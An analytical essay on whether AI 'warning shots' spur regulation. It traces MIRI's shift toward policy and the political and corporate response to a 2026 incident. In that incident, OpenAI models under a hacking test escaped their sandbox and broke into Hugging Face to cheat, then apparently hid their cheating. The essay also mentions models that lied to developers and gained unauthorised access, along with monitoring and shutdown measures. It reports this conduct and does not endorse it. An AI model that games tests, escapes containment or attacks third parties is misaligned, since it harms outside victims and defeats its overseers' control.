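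Durland's worry describes 2024 and 2025 rather well. The prediction of steadily stricter rules was least accurate in Washington, where federal testing requirements disappeared while models were becoming more capable. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* (2026) says that state and federal legislators "failed to act quickly enough". Europe and the American states did move in the direction Barnett predicted. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Barnett forecast that developers would also have to look for such deception, which this provision does not require. His forecast extends to 2035, so it could still come true.

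Barnett thought the timing showed that language models, not any special effort by EAs, had prompted governments to act. Ulrik Horn replied that EA funding and research might be part of the reason, and Siebe Rozendal added that earlier work had made it easy for Hinton and Bengio to read the arguments and speak openly. Soares had asked why the voices of reason should be louder in 2041 than in 2021. If Horn and Rozendal are right, those voices were already louder in 2023, partly because of years of preparation.

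### Soares and MIRI turn to governments

Soares gave his view of the Bletchley summit the day before it opened, in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). The British government had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Soares called most of the requests "fine", but thought other steps mattered much more. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that laboratories could use, monitor AI chips, halt the development of better ones, appoint independent risk assessors and plan for what to do at "the brink". He thought the main goal should be an indefinite pause on progress toward AGI. He gave every company he reviewed an F, ranking Anthropic and OpenAI highest and Meta lowest.

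Soares saw some use in testing models for dangerous abilities, mainly because the tests "might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown is necessary". This is close to hoping for a warning shot, though one that researchers produce on purpose. But he also asked what would happen if the tests found dangerous abilities and the leading laboratories stopped, but smaller groups were not far behind. He had not seen others discuss a plan for that.

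In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Bourgon had taken over from Soares, who became MIRI's president. In a follow-up that May, MIRI said more bluntly that it wanted the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it feared ordinary legislation would be "ground down into ineffective compromises". Four months later, Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

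In 2022 Soares advised against relying on governments, but a year later he was asking them to do more than any government had ever done about a new technology. Bourgon said MIRI had changed because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and officials had turned out to be more receptive than it expected. He attended the Senate forum and wrote that MIRI "would not have predicted this level of interest" at the start of 2023. He still called policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan was even less likely to succeed.

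The two positions are compatible, since a person can work for an outcome they think is improbable. But MIRI's explanation partly supports Soares's critics, because people had started to wake up sooner than MIRI expected and without a disaster. Bourgon also hoped that early policy work could be built on later, for example after "a major, but not existential, AI related disaster", so MIRI was now preparing for the kind of event that Soares had said would probably not change much.

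At least one person at MIRI disagreed, and used a note in the strategy update to recommend persuading decision-makers at AI companies instead. They doubted that regulation would achieve much in the next one to three years, and they were right, at least about the United States.

### Preparing for a shock

By August 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky were again describing the world's response as close to nothing. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they list AI models that cheated on coding problems, lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and call humanity's reaction "a collective shrug". They say this is partly because each case happened in the least worrying way possible, rarely and in contrived experiments. They also argue that a system weak enough for people to stop would not be a superintelligence, so after a real disaster AI companies could blame criminals, or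 say the model wasn't clever enough, and ask to build a better one.

*The Lemoine Effect* offers a more general reason why people dismiss warnings about AI. Soares and Yudkowsky named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed in 2022 for saying that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, so others correctly dismiss it, and by the time the technology justifies the alarm, society has learned not to take it seriously.

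The effect fits Sydney well, but MIRI's own history is a counterexample. For two decades MIRI was among the most easily alarmed, and most people who heard its warning of extinction dismissed it. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies still endorsed a similar warning in 2023. A dismissed warning can evidently gain support later, when respected people repeat it and the technology has visibly improved. The claim on the same page that the world "has done nothing in response" is also too strong. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it planned tests for models that deceive their operators.

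According to the website, a warning shot might work, but humanity "has to be ready for it", with people in governments already worried about superintelligence and prepared to act. Soares's claim is conditional here, unlike in the 2022 title.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, reached a similar view in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this will minimise costs and suffering. The deaths come to light one hospital at a time, with explanations such as a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore concludes that a warning shot works only on people who already know what such an event would mean, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Elmore met these conditions when ChatGPT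 appeared, and left a job in another field because of it. A commenter replied that ChatGPT had also set off a burst of policy-making, "even though not much ended up sticking".

Preparation is a plausible condition, and the 2023 record gives it some support, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because defenders can explain any weak response by saying that people were not prepared enough. Elmore's version is easier to check, because somebody could find out before an incident what people believe and what they would want done.

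Soares does not appear to have published a retrospective on the 2022 post. The nearest equivalent is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), a look back at the book's first year that he wrote with Yudkowsky and Duncan Sabien. He came closer to an explanation in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a September 2025 interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. Soares said there was little appetite for a halt "mostly because people haven't noticed the issue", and cited the ban on CFCs as proof that countries can act together once they notice a problem. This is more hopeful than his 2022 argument, which relied heavily on the pandemic because governments had failed to act even though everyone had noticed it.

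## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 and the response to it

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that they obtained some private data but that the immediate consequences were limited. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible.

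Many people called the incident a warning shot, and on 26 August OpenAI did too. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company described it as a warning "for us and for the world" that AI agents can now take dangerous actions no human directed.

Others thought this gave the machines too much credit and the company too little blame. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI as a contractor, called "machines gone rogue" the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem, in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). Khlaaf told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because OpenAI had let the models connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often cut sensitive systems off from the internet physically. The security expert Marcus Hutchins saw OpenAI's disclosure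 as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

OpenAI's own account supports much of this criticism. One of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how important those signs were. The company had not applied the safeguards from its public products to the test. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. Better precautions would probably have prevented the break-in.

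But poor precautions explain only why OpenAI failed to stop the models, not why the models attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. The two readings also lead to different remedies. If careless security was the cause, governments should require better security. If stronger models will keep finding ways out, as an unnamed OpenAI employee suggested to Booth, security alone may not be enough, and the case for limiting development is stronger. Gwern's remark that a warning shot is a conclusion applies here too, since the two sides largely agree on what happened but interpret it differently.

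### How the incident rates as a warning shot

A 2026 analysis on LessWrong lists eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce effective action. It applies them to pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, but not to an escape like this one, so the grades below are this report's own.

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: the event is plausible | Pass | It happened |
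| Timely: there is still time to prevent the larger danger | Uncertain | Some experts expect AI to automate AI research within two years |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Fail | No deaths and no visible disruption to daily life |
| Sudden: people experience it as a single moment | Pass | OpenAI's disclosure came in one announcement |
| Unexpected: it surprises its audience | Uncertain | It surprised many outsiders, but AI companies had seen smaller escapes |
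| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI said its models did it |
| Backlash: it turns people against further development | Uncertain | Some called for a pause, others for better cyber defence |
| Response ready: a workable policy has well-placed advocates | Uncertain | A shutdown bill was ready, but there was no agreed plan for restraint |

The failing grade for impact is disputable, because people did notice the incident. But according to the analysis, a cyberattack makes an impression by disrupting everyday life. Its main example is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages across the south-eastern United States. More sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid left little lasting impression outside the security world. By that standard the Hugging Face incident should have faded quickly, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed soon afterwards that few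 people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. The response that followed was larger than the grades would suggest. Either a warning shot can be less dramatic than that standard requires, or other events caused much of the response.

### What the companies did

OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible for the incident and delayed its most advanced training runs. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). Eight days later its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and OpenAI reported significant costs and delays. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

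The company now requires automated systems to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

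These pauses were a form of restraint, since they stopped work that would otherwise have gone ahead. They support Hubinger and Shah, who argued in 2022 that a warning shot might matter mainly through its effect on companies. The transfer of staff also resembles the shift towards alignment that Larsen forecast. But OpenAI chose how long each pause lasted, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to stop or to stay stopped. The need for a second pause suggests that the first precautions were not enough.

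OpenAI did not abandon its commercial plans either. A week after the disclosure, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the strongest models available to the public. The pauses delayed some of OpenAI's work, but there is little sign that they changed the company's direction.

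People across the industry also asked for outside limits. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, and Altman promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, as Giella reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

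Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape the rules to their own advantage.

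Soares had described enormous forces in favour of rushing ahead with AI, and now the heads of the companies developing it were asking for a slower pace. That is a notable change, though a company gives up far less by calling for a law than by stopping alone. Most of these companies' leaders had also endorsed the 2023 warning about extinction risk from AI, and their companies continued to develop it.

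### Disclosure laws and Congress

No law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Booth explained that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reporting only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act was also not yet in force.

The law's sponsor, the New York legislator Alex Bores, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version that the governor signed. If Bores is right, the law did not cover the first widely recognised warning shot because lobbying had already weakened it.

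In Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require the largest AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report dangerous incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system only after such an incident, and could fine the company up to $20 million a day for defying the order.

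Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not have covered the incident that drew attention to it. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test when they escaped. That exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the model mainly responsible was for internal use. The draft is dated 13 July, before either company had said anything publicly about the incident, so the incident cannot have inspired it.

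Most of the other activity in Congress came in September. On the 10th, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Hawley said it was reckless of OpenAI to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. The same day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

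Hawley then chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, which Liu described in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Altman declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the break-in and that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, said of the recent incidents: "These are our warning shots." Daniel Kokotajlo, who had replied to Soares in 2022, also testified.

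The senators took the danger seriously, but several worried that restraint would help China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, warned that slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage. A commenter on Soares's post had predicted this reaction. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, questioned the assumption that China would not restrain AI, asking why a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents run loose.

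The proposal closest to what Soares wants is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The existence of such a bill is a change from 2022, but in September the Senate blocked even a much narrower one. That bill, by the Republican John Kennedy, would have required developers to install a way to shut their systems down, according to Giella.

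By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing advanced AI, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting states keep stronger protections, but had not yet published the new text.

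The prospects for AI legislation may improve in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress and AI will still be one of the few subjects with bipartisan support. But Trump said before the November elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

### The White House

The administration preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed a set of such commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the title does not mean that the Accord deals with superintelligence in Soares's sense. Five days later, Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

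The Accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outside audits would go further than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which several companies had not fully carried out. But the Accord is also voluntary, and an audit does not by itself limit what a company may build.

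Trump's own statements were mixed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November he said he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). The White House had moved from dismissing the danger to adopting some measures, but it openly rejected anything stronger.

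### How much of the response the incident caused

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone and that the leading companies were not acting responsibly. Hawley opened his inquiry two days later, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. ABC News reported that lawmakers seemed to be responding to Coxon as well as to the break-in, and Kapko noted in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Hawley used the recent warnings of extinction to support the inquiry.

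The timing does not establish how much of the response the incident caused. Congress is usually away in August, and OpenAI published its full report only at the end of that month, so much of the political response would probably have waited until September anyway. The incident may also have contributed to the resignations, in which case it caused part of their effect. By November, a series of technical failures affecting air travel and banking had given further cause for concern, although Clayton said an investigation had ruled out a cyberattack.

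The evidence that the incident prompted the response is clearest for OpenAI, which linked its first pause and new rules to the incident. But OpenAI also cited the abilities of its upcoming Astra model as a separate reason for stronger safeguards. The evidence is weakest for the White House, whose Accord came ten weeks after the disclosure and three weeks after Coxon's resignation.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a Substack essay, argues that little about the July hack was new and asks why it had such an effect. In April, for example, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access during internal use; a researcher found out when the model emailed them. The July incident may have had more effect because it had an outside victim, which had already gone to the police and the public.

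### Krueger's case that no disaster is needed

The AI safety researcher David Krueger argued after the incident that people should stop counting on a catastrophe to make governments act. Krueger thought most people had not paid attention to the danger or did not understand it, rather than being indifferent to it, so public statements and relatively harmless incidents like this one could eventually be enough. Krueger had seen concern grow for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses might also turn voters against AI without any accident.

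This is much closer to what Soares said in his September 2025 interview than to his 2022 argument from the pandemic.

Krueger objects to such comparisons, arguing that politicians could usually wait for a disaster because their own lives were not clearly at risk, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. A critic of Soares had made a similar point in 2022. COVID-19 does not fit this theory well, since Trump was hospitalized with it in 2020 but did not ban gain-of-function research until his second term.

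A commenter objected that most people's beliefs about AI are emotional, and that abstract predictions rarely change them. The commenter agreed that no real disaster was necessary, but thought people would need something equally vivid, such as a detailed fictional scenario. The months after July give some support to both Krueger and the commenter. Politicians held hearings and wrote bills even though they had suffered no harm, as Krueger would expect, but few treated AI as a threat to their own lives.

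Krueger thinks that leaders who understood the risk would treat it like a possible war with a rival power, and compares it to nuclear weapons, whose potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But those governments built the weapons, as a commenter on Soares's post had already pointed out. Senators who fear falling behind China already see AI partly as a contest with a rival, and they take that as a reason to keep developing it.
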